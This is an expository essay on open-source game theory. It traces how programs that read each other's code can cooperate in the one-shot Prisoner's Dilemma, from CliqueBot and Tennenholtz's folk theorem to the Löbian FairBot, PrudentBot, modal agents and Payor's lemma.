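# Cooperation between programs that read each other's code: from provability-logic agents to academic open-source game theory

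## Games in which programs read each other's code

Open-source game theory is the study of games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before making a move. Economists and computer scientists have worked on such games since the 1980s. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating, yet each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Being able to read source code changes the game because a program can base its move on how the opposing program works. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) suggests that such games could model real AI agents, smart contracts and transparent institutions.

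In 2013 and 2014, a group from LessWrong, an internet forum on rationality and AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, used mathematical logic to show that two differently written programs can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without either being exploitable. Their construction addressed a problem that academic work on such programs had faced from the start.

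### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row gets one more by defecting in either case, so game theorists say that defection dominates. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

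Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used this same matrix and listed two weaker arguments for defection. Defection guarantees at least 1, while cooperation may bring 0. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing their choice alone. Players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game if they do not know when it will end, because they can answer a defection in one round by defecting in the next, but a one-shot game has no later round in which to respond.

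In 1966 the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperating all the same. If both players are fully rational and in the same situation, they will reason alike and choose alike. Either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each, so a rational player should cooperate. Howard found this "clearly an unusual argument", and to avoid questions of free will and backwards causation, he replaced the people with programs. He took up a suggestion by the economist Ken Binmore to study games between players who wear their Gödel numbers on their foreheads (a Gödel number is an integer that encodes a text, here the text of a program). Binmore regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, but Howard reached the opposite conclusion.

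### Program equilibrium and CliqueBot

In a program game, each player submits a program. Each program receives the other programs' source code as input and outputs its player's move in the underlying game. If Row submits p and Column submits q, the moves are p(q) and q(p), and the players receive the payoffs for those moves. A program that never halts would leave the outcome undefined, so the rules have to deal with such programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) allows for a default move, such as defection, when a program fails to halt. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) admits only programs without loops, which always halt.

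Tennenholtz also named the solution concept "program equilibrium". A set of submitted programs is a program equilibrium if no player gains by changing only their own program. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

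If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so Column's CliqueBot defects. Row then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both payoffs are worse than 2. The same is true for Column, so the pair is a program equilibrium with full cooperation in a one-shot game.

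The dominance argument is still valid, but it compares Row's two moves while holding Column's move fixed, and in the program game Column's move depends on which program Row submits. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, since a player who faces DefectBot can get no more than 1. Access to source code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

CliqueBot needs access to its own text, but it can't contain a full copy of itself, because the text would then be infinitely long. Howard solved this with a trick that programmers now call quining. His text consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that a proposed text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Only this text passes the test, even though it contains no full copy of itself. Howard also published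 a 37-line BASIC program that does the same job.

He also imagined a tournament in which every entrant plays every other once. If five programs that always defect play against each other and five copies of the self-recognising program, each defector faces nine opponents that all defect against it, and scores 9 points. Each self-recogniser scores 2 points against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

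The weakness appears when two programmers work separately. If one of them adds a comment to CliqueBot, the altered program still compares its opponent's code with its own, but its own code now includes the comment. When it plays the original, each program finds a mismatch and defects. The players get 1 each instead of the 2 each that identical copies would have got, even though the machine skips the comment when it runs the program. Either player could fix this by adopting the other's text, but if both did so at once, their programs would still differ.

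Howard saw at once that a few extra spaces in a line are enough to split a population into types that cooperate among themselves and defect on everyone else. He remarked that such behaviour is "scarcely unknown in the real world". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which came out of the LessWrong and MIRI work, compared a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. It also separated two properties. A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects. Cooperation is robust if it survives changes in how the opponent's program is written. CliqueBot is unexploitable, but its cooperation is not at all robust.

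Programs can be changed to cooperate with more than exact copies of themselves. Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that otherwise different programs could still recognise each other. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, defined a "kinship-recognizing" program that cooperates with similar programs as well as exact copies. A programmer can also add a list of approved opponents. But as Barasz and colleagues objected, someone then has to do all the reasoning beforehand, and the program cannot work out for itself whether a new opponent is worth cooperating with.

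The obvious fix would be to compare what programs do instead of how they are written. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) considered this in *Program equilibrium* and pointed out that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Text comparison may be brittle, but Tennenholtz used it to show that in any finite game, with any number of players, every feasible payoff that gives each player at least what they can secure alone is reached in some program equilibrium. This is a folk theorem, a kind of result familiar from repeated games.

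Tennenholtz's theorem is that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. He counts a list of payoffs as feasible if the players can produce it, on average, by each choosing a move at random and independently of the others. A list is individually rational if it gives every player at least their threat value, which is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible to what they do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat value is 1, because the best reply to a defector is to defect.

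The proof generalises CliqueBot. Every player submits the same program, which lists the strategy each player must follow to produce the target payoffs and, for each player, how the others should act to hold that player to the threat value. The program first checks every other player's code against its own. If player i's code differs, it plays its part in punishing player i. If all the codes match, it plays the target strategy listed for the player it is acting for. A player who deviates alone therefore gets at most the threat value. The target payoff is at least that much, so the player gains nothing by deviating.

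The other half has a short proof for two players. A player can always submit a program that ignores the opponent's code and plays the random mix of actions with the highest guaranteed average payoff. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, that average equals the threat value, so no equilibrium can give that player less.

In repeated games, players punish a deviation in a later round, but a program that reads the other players' code can punish it in the same move, because it finds the deviation in the code before anyone has acted.

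This also supports outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Suppose the target has Row always cooperating and Column cooperating three times in four. Row averages 1.5 and Column 2.25. Both figures exceed 1, so a pair of programs can enforce this unequal outcome just as firmly as one that gives each player 2. The theorem does not show why players would reach one equilibrium rather than another, and every equilibrium in its proof requires all players to submit identical program text. Later folk theorems for programs that simulate their opponents do not have this requirement.

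### Contracts, lotteries and running time

Others found the cooperative equilibrium before Tennenholtz. Shortly before his article went to print, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had independently proved the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Oesterheld credits the economist Ariel Rubinstein with a folk theorem for program games in a 1998 book, six years before Tennenholtz's article. Most later work in economics widened the range of payoffs or of games.

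Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate this limit with a game in which each of two players may fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If one fights and the other relinquishes, the fighter gets 10 and the other 0. If both relinquish, both get 0. The fair and efficient solution is to toss a coin for who fights, which gives each player 5 on average. Players who randomise separately cannot achieve this, because they will sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. Their best equal payoff is 3.125 each, which they get when each fights with probability 5/8.

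Kalai and colleagues closed the gap for two-player games. In their model, players choose commitment devices that respond to each other and carry out a joint lottery. Each player can also play the original game without committing.

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) uses a similar lottery, which a one-bit version can illustrate. Each player tosses a coin and writes the result into the program as a 0 or a 1. The programs compare the rest of their code as before. If it matches, Row fights when the two bits are equal, and Column fights when they differ. As long as one player tosses a fair coin, the result is fair whatever bit the other picks, so neither player can bias the lottery alone.

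Fortnow's main concern was running time. He allowed arbitrary programs, including ones that might never stop. Each step of computation multiplies the player's payoff by a number slightly below 1, and a player whose program never halts gets nothing. His equilibrium programs first compare code. If the code doesn't match, they simulate the deviating program to find its move, then choose the reply that leaves the deviating player with the lowest payoff. Tennenholtz's programs must choose a punishment without this information, so Fortnow's punishment is harsher and can sustain more agreements. It even works in a game with no Nash equilibrium, where two players each name an integer and the player with the larger one wins 100. Fortnow's programs split the prize almost evenly, because if one program deviates, the other simulates it and names the next integer up.

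*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) approaches the subject through contract law and private information. Its players write contracts that depend on the other players' contracts. A folk theorem holds when everyone knows everyone's payoffs, but when players have private information, the contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central planner could arrange.

The running example in Peters and Szentes (2009), the working version of their paper, is a pair of states that exempt each other's residents from income tax. A state wants to exempt residents of any state with a "reciprocal" law, but a reciprocal law is one that exempts residents of states with reciprocal laws, so the definition is circular. Peters and Szentes solved this with Gödel numbers. Their method can be illustrated with a contract template that has a blank in it: "cooperate if the other contract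 has the number of the text obtained by taking text number __ and writing that same number into its own blank". When the blank is filled with the template's own number, the text obtained is the completed contract, so the contract refers to itself by number without containing itself. This is an arithmetic version of CliqueBot, and it is sensitive to wording in the same way.

### Circular conditions and endless simulation

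Kalai and colleagues made their devices respond to the opposing device, never to the move it produces. A commitment such as "I will cooperate if you cooperate" would be simpler because it doesn't refer to the other program's text. But they explain that economists avoided such commitments because two of them together can fit no outcome, or more than one. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by 50 dollars, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to matching the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. If one commits to matching and the other to mismatching, no outcome fits.

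Van der Hoek and colleagues accepted the circularity and studied it. In their model, a strategy is a tree of decisions, each with a condition on what the players do. These conditions may refer to moves not yet made. An outcome is called coherent if every move in it satisfies the condition attached to it. Cooperation in this model does not depend on how a strategy is worded. A player who writes "cooperate if it is not the case that the other does not cooperate" gets the same results as one who writes "cooperate if the other cooperates".

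The model has the problem that Kalai and colleagues had wanted to avoid, which is that a pair of strategies may have several coherent outcomes or none. If each player cooperates exactly when the other does, they may both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each, and the model does not determine which. If even one player uses a perverse strategy such as "cooperate if and only if I defect", no outcome is coherent. Van der Hoek and colleagues replied that games may also have several Nash equilibria, or none in pure strategies, and that nobody discards the concept for that reason. This seems a fair defence of the model as a description of reasonable outcomes. But a program has to return a move, and Barasz and colleagues objected that a method which may yield two answers or none is not an algorithm that anyone could submit.

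A programmer might try to turn the condition into an algorithm by running the opponent's code. The program feeds its own source to the opponent's program and copies the output. It defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. But when it meets another program of the same design, neither returns an answer, because the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on forever.

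A time limit ends the regress but leads to mutual defection. Howard considered programs that simulate their opponent for N steps, copy its move if the simulation finishes, and defect otherwise. Simulating N steps takes more than N steps because of the bookkeeping, so two such programs with the same N both run out of time and defect. Both still defect if one has a larger N, because the program with the smaller limit runs out of time and defects, and the other now has time to simulate this and copy it.

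### Provability and Löb's theorem

One can often tell what a program will do without running it. For example, anyone who reads DefectBot's code can conclude that it defects against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues let programs draw conclusions of this kind by searching for proofs about each other, which requires a precise notion of proof.

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and induction. By induction, if a property holds for zero, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every whole number. With Gödel numbering, the text of a program can be encoded as an integer, and the steps of a computation as operations on integers. A claim such as "CliqueBot defects against DefectBot" can therefore be written as a statement of arithmetic, which PA may be able to prove.

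Proofs are finite texts too, so they have numbers. "There is a proof of P in PA" is therefore a statement of arithmetic. Logicians write it □P and read the box as "it is provable that". □P is a different statement from P. If P is "this program cooperates", then □P is "there is a proof in PA that this program cooperates".

PA is sound if everything it proves is true of the whole numbers. Mathematicians generally assume that it is, and Barasz and colleagues rely on this assumption to show that a program that cooperates only when it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates cannot be exploited. For a single statement P, soundness means □P → P, "if P is provable, then P".

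Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. The same holds for any system of the usual kind that contains PA.

This is strange because it means PA cannot prove even some modest, true conditionals. For example, let P be the statement "7 is even". The conditional is then "if PA proves that 7 is even, then 7 is even". Given that PA is sound, this is true, since PA never proves that 7 is even and a conditional with a false first half counts as true. But if PA could prove the conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 7 is even. So PA cannot prove the conditional. In general, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can prove P itself.

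Logicians usually read Löb's theorem as a limit on what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, but it can also be used to obtain proofs. If the system has an independent proof of □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true), it also proves P. A program's code can supply that independent proof, as it does for FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

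## Cooperate if cooperation can be proved: the modal agents of 2013 and 2014

When FairBot plays against its own copy, each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If PA proves P, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true. PA can establish this conditional, □P → P, from FairBot's code alone. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

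CliqueBot cooperates with its copy too. FairBot's advantage is that it also cooperates with programs whose text is different.

### From a forum puzzle to a paper

The idea began as a puzzle on LessWrong. In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer, described two programs that know their own code and each other's. Each searches every possible proof up to some enormous length for one that shows the two programs return the same value. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it does not. The programs may use different proof systems and length limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had proposed cooperating if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do, and Slepnev meant his programs as a formal version of this strategy. Until then, forum members could make the strategy work only by appealing to symmetry. Slepnev thought he could prove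 that his two programs would cooperate, but he warned that he had studied the logic for only four days. One reader suggested that the programs could give each other their proofs, because checking a proof takes far less work than finding one.

MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the result, starts in December 2011, when Slepnev posted joint work with Vladimir Nesov that gave the programs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. With it, a program can check at once whether a proof exists, without keeping track of length limits.

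Slepnev then tried to write an academic paper and found it hard to say exactly what made the new cooperation more robust than CliqueBot's. Suppose a "minor" change to a program is one that leaves its moves against every opponent as they were. Adding a comment to CliqueBot is then not a minor change, because the altered program cooperates with a different text. By this definition CliqueBot's cooperation survives all minor changes. In *Loebian cooperation, version 2* (Slepnev, 2012), he avoided the problem by describing a whole set of programs. A program belongs to the set if it meets two conditions:

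- It never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.
- A fixed formal theory has a short proof that the program cooperates with any opponent for which the theory can prove, within a larger length limit, that both make the same move.

Any two programs in the set cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium. The set includes different implementations of the same search, programs with slightly higher limits, and programs that use stronger theories.

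Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Yudkowsky developed the general theory at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. They published it as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and wrote a shorter version, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), for a 2014 workshop of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The shorter version credits an unpublished draft by Slepnev with the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself.

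### Two differently written FairBots

LaVictoire and colleagues called it a "tidy logical accident" that the two players in the proof above are the same program. Their fuller proof treats the players as separate implementations. Let A be the statement that Row's FairBot cooperates with Column's, and B the statement that Column's cooperates with Row's. The symbol ∧ means "and". PA proves each of these lines:

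1. □A → B and □B → A. Column's FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of A, and Row's cooperates if there is a proof of B. Both facts follow from the code.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This joins the two conditionals in line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This chains line 3 to line 2.
5. A ∧ B. Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in the place of P.

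PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, and the proof doesn't require comparing their texts. Each program finds the proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and each player gets 2.

The same argument with defection in place of cooperation fails at its first line, where PA would have to show that if there is a proof that Row's FairBot defects, then Column's FairBot defects. Column's FairBot defects only if there is no proof that Row's cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including both that Row's FairBot defects and that it cooperates, so Column's FairBot would cooperate. PA cannot rule this out without proving its own consistency.

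Löb's theorem explains why PA cannot do this. Here ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and ¬ means "not". The statement that PA is consistent is ¬□⊥ ("there is no proof of a contradiction"), which is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved this conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. If PA is consistent, it therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

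FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA is sound, because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does. No program can get 3 against FairBot, so the best possible payoff is 2. Another FairBot gets 2, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

The agreement extends across programming languages. Howard wrote his self-recognising program in BASIC, while McAfee defined his as a formula in the theory of computable functions, so the two would have defected against each other. As LaVictoire and colleagues pointed out, a FairBot in BASIC would cooperate with a FairBot in McAfee's formalism. The two FairBots may even search for proofs in different systems, as long as both systems prove everything that some common system proves, and the common system can carry out the five-line argument. For example, a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent would cooperate with one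 that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The second system is unsound, however, so its FairBot loses the guarantee against exploitation. It would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and that program in fact defects.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. LaVictoire had earlier designed a program that defected against CooperateBot, but it did not cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found a better program only after Barasz and Herreshoff wrote software to compute the outcomes of matches.

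The result was PrudentBot, which cooperates if it finds proofs of two statements:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot (provable in PA).
- The opponent defects against DefectBot (provable in PA+1).

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. The requirement about DefectBot makes PrudentBot defect against CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.

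PrudentBot needs PA+1 because of FairBot's match against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA does prove that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires the assumption that PA is consistent, which PA+1 contains and PA does not. If PrudentBot looked for both proofs in PA, it would never find a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against a copy of itself, because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot for the same reason FairBot does.

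Because the DefectBot test uses PA+1, PA can verify that FairBot passes it. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates, and FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that PrudentBot does. Löb's theorem resolves this circularity as before, so both cooperate. The argument also works for two PrudentBots.

The table gives the payoff to the program on the left in each match.

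| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, which Barasz and colleagues defined as programs whose moves depend only on what PA can prove about their opponents' moves. A formula gives each agent's condition for cooperating. In these formulas, p means "the opponent cooperates with me", q means "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot", and ⊤ is a statement that is always true.

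| Program | Cooperates if and only if | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | 1 |

The last part of PrudentBot's formula means that PA proves "if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot", which is equivalent to PA+1 proving that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

An agent of rank 0 uses only the opponent's move against itself. An agent of higher rank may also use the opponent's moves against particular agents of lower rank, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot. In full, X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of lower rank and a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

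[X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)]).

Here [X(Z)] means "X cooperates with Z", and ↔ means "if and only if". Every statement about an opponent's move must appear inside a box.

When players set conditions on each other's moves, several outcomes may fit those conditions, or none may. Van der Hoek and colleagues had accepted this difficulty, and the boxes solve it. If each player cooperates exactly when it is *provable* that the other does, only one outcome is possible. By a theorem of provability logic, the branch of logic that deals with the box, any such system of formulas has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an encyclopedia-style introduction, adds that this logic is decidable, so a computer can find the solution without searching through proofs.

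### Working out a match

The usual method evaluates formulas in a chain of "possible worlds", a device that comes from Saul Kripke. The worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement □P is true at a world if P is true at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥. At world 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at world 0.

At world 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not. Assuming, as before, that PA is sound, all these systems are consistent, so the move a program actually makes is the one it makes at every world from some point on. For the formulas that arise in these matches, PA proves a statement exactly when it is true at every world, and PA+1 proves it exactly when it is true from world 1 upwards.

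Because each program's formula refers to the opponent's moves only inside boxes, a program's move at one world depends only on moves at lower worlds. One can therefore compute the moves in order, starting at world 0.

FairBot against FairBot is the easiest case. At world 0 both boxed conditions are true, so both programs cooperate. At world 1 each program's action depends only on what the other did at world 0, so both cooperate again. The same happens at every later world.

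Against DefectBot, FairBot's condition becomes □⊥. This is true at world 0 and false from world 1 upwards, so FairBot defects. PA cannot prove that it defects because FairBot cooperates at world 0. PA+1 excludes world 0 and can prove it.

When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, p and q are true at every world because CooperateBot always cooperates, and so is □p. PrudentBot's condition for cooperating then reduces to □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which simplifies to □□⊥. Since □⊥ is true only at world 0, □□⊥ is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3.

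| Program and opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Higher worlds | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | Defect |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | Defect |

### Only behaviour counts

Barasz and colleagues proved that modal agents respond only to their opponents' behaviour. If PA proves that two programs make the same move against every opponent, a modal agent makes the same move against both, however different their source code is. This is because an opponent enters a modal agent's formula only through statements about its moves, and if PA proves two such statements equivalent, one can replace the other inside a provability operator. The agent never has to determine whether two programs behave alike, which no algorithm can do in general.

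CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent, because it defects against a reworded program that is logically equivalent to itself.

Another theorem explains why PrudentBot has to check how its opponent plays against DefectBot. If PA proves that a rank-0 agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Let φ(p) be the agent's formula, where p is the statement that the opponent cooperates with it. Against CooperateBot, p is true, and against FairBot, p is equivalent to the statement that PA proves the agent cooperates. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that this is provable, so p is provably true in this match too. The formula then gives the same answer in both matches. A modal agent that cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot must therefore check how its opponent plays against some third program.

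### Obstacles to an optimal program

The next step would be to show that PrudentBot, or some other modal agent, is the best of its kind. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues also found three obstacles to a weaker standard of optimality that applies only to modal agents.

TrollBot cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1. To get TrollBot to cooperate, a program has to cooperate with DefectBot and get 0 in that game. More generally, if two modal agents play differently against some modal opponent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another does the reverse.

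JustBot cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with *FairBot*. It makes the same move as FairBot against every opponent, so every modal agent must treat the two alike. But a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else exploits JustBot and gets 3. A player would want to defect against JustBot and cooperate with FairBot, but no modal agent can do both.

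WaitFairBot has a version for each number K. Version K defects at every world up to K, just as DefectBot does, and after that cooperates only if PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Any modal agent reasons to only a finite depth, so one that defects against DefectBot will fail to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. A FairBot that searched for proofs in PA+(K+1) would achieve mutual cooperation with version K but fail with a higher-numbered version.

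When the group announced the paper on LessWrong, one reader complained that this amounts to defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter than oneself. A reply disagreed. A clever program can settle easy cases with simple proofs and keep its deeper reasoning for hard ones, and FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with some programs designed this way. They defect when they cannot work out how the other program will respond to them.

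Barasz and colleagues thought PrudentBot was good enough against the modal agents it was likely to meet, since nobody trying to win would write TrollBot or JustBot. They left open whether a useful definition of optimality exists. A later commenter on Arbital thought that it probably does not, and said the framework illustrated basic ideas but was no longer essential to MIRI's research.

### The dispute over CooperateBot

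PrudentBot improves on FairBot only if a program ought to defect against CooperateBot. The obvious objection is that FairBot is right to cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates.

LaVictoire and colleagues answered with an example. You have a mild cold and are deciding whether to go out, where you would infect other people. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put you in hospital, from where it might cause a full outbreak, though this is very unlikely. With suitable payoffs, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, and the virus is CooperateBot. Nobody thinks you should infect your friends to repay it. The world is full of things that do not predict your actions and happen not to harm you. LaVictoire made the same point when announcing the paper, using the example of rocks that have not fallen on anyone.

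They allowed for two exceptions. If a virus could predict its host's behaviour and act on the prediction, it might be worth negotiating with. And a player who cares about the other party's welfare has different payoffs, so the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

This is a convincing answer for a single match in which the payoffs already include everything the player cares about. It is weaker when other programs can read from the player's code how it treats CooperateBot. For example, FairBot gets 2 and PrudentBot gets 1 against a program that cooperates only with those that PA proves to cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that rewards others for cooperating with a defenceless player is not so far-fetched, even if Barasz and colleagues could dismiss TrollBot as perverse. Whether PrudentBot's extra point against CooperateBot is worth having depends on which other programs it meets,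 and the theorems about modal agents do not determine that.

Others have objected to the test itself, which judges a program by a hypothetical match against DefectBot. In the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a LessWrong post, one reader called the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked". The post's author proposed a program that instead considers what the opponent would do in the present match if there were a proof that the program cooperates, and what it would do if there were a proof that the program defects. But this program failed to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot's defection in the second case follows only if PA is consistent, and the program can't assume this at the point where it needs to. PrudentBot gets the assumption from PA+1.

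### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem has a fairly intricate proof, which relies on a specially built sentence that refers to its own provability. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023), the mathematician Andrew Critch presented an alternative that he credited to James Payor. Write ⊢ for "PA proves". Payor's lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof takes six lines:

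1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). If x is true, any conditional that ends in x is true.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). This is line 1 with a box applied to both sides, which is legitimate because whatever follows provably from something provable is itself provable.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x. Lines 2 and 3 form a chain.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x). PA has just proved line 4, so it can prove that line 4 is provable.
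6. ⊢ x. Line 5 supplies the condition in line 3.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) interprets the lemma for a group of people. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma assumes that the group will cooperate once it has verified that it is trustworthy, and concludes that everyone cooperates.

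Critch applied this to three agents that may use different extensions of PA. Each cooperates if it can prove that a proof of everyone's cooperation, valid in all three systems, would be enough for everyone to cooperate. It follows that all three cooperate. He counted about 6 lines of logic for this argument, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* measures the difference by the number of worlds each argument needs. Showing that two such programs cooperate takes two worlds, while its author's earlier argument for FairBot took four.

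A reader worried that, in logic, "if there is such a proof, everyone cooperates" is also true when there is no such proof, so an agent that could show that no proof exists would cooperate for no good reason. The reply was that no agent can show this, because a consistent system cannot prove that any given statement is unprovable. Even so, the connection between an agent's own choice and the other's response is still only this weak kind of "if", which is true whenever its condition is false. Payor himself was dissatisfied with the older, Löbian proofs because he wanted agents to see that mutual cooperation was possible and then choose it.

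The lemma may also be useful where Löb's theorem fails. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma holds even in the weakest standard modal logic, whereas Löb's theorem fails in theories that assign probabilities to statements about themselves. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* proves a version in which the box means that a statement's probability exceeds a fixed threshold. In May 2026, LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma* still described cooperation under uncertainty as something the lemma would provide "if it works out".

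### Whether there is only one FairBot

By 2026, forum members had three definitions that looked different. Let A be "this program cooperates" and B "the opponent cooperates":

- The 2014 FairBot: A ↔ □B.
- Slepnev's program from 2010, without its length limit: A ↔ □(A ↔ B).
- The program that Payor's lemma suggests: A ↔ □(□A → B).

*Is there only one FairBot* (2026) explains that all three are the same agent. Replacing A with □B on the right-hand side of Payor's version gives □(□□B → B). If PA proves B, it proves any conditional that ends in B, so □B implies this formula. Conversely, suppose PA proves □□B → B. PA also proves □B → □□B, so it proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B. The formula is therefore equivalent to □B, and because such definitions have only one solution, the agent is FairBot. So for two players, Payor's lemma gives a shorter proof of cooperation but not a new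 program.

Another question in the post was whether FairBot is the only rank-0 modal agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. A reader who worked on the problem with the AI model Claude replied that it is, among agents whose formulas have no box inside another box. Only four of those agents are unexploitable, and of these only FairBot cooperates with itself. FairBot is not the only one if nested boxes are allowed, because the agent A ↔ □□B, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves the opponent's cooperation, is also unexploitable and cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

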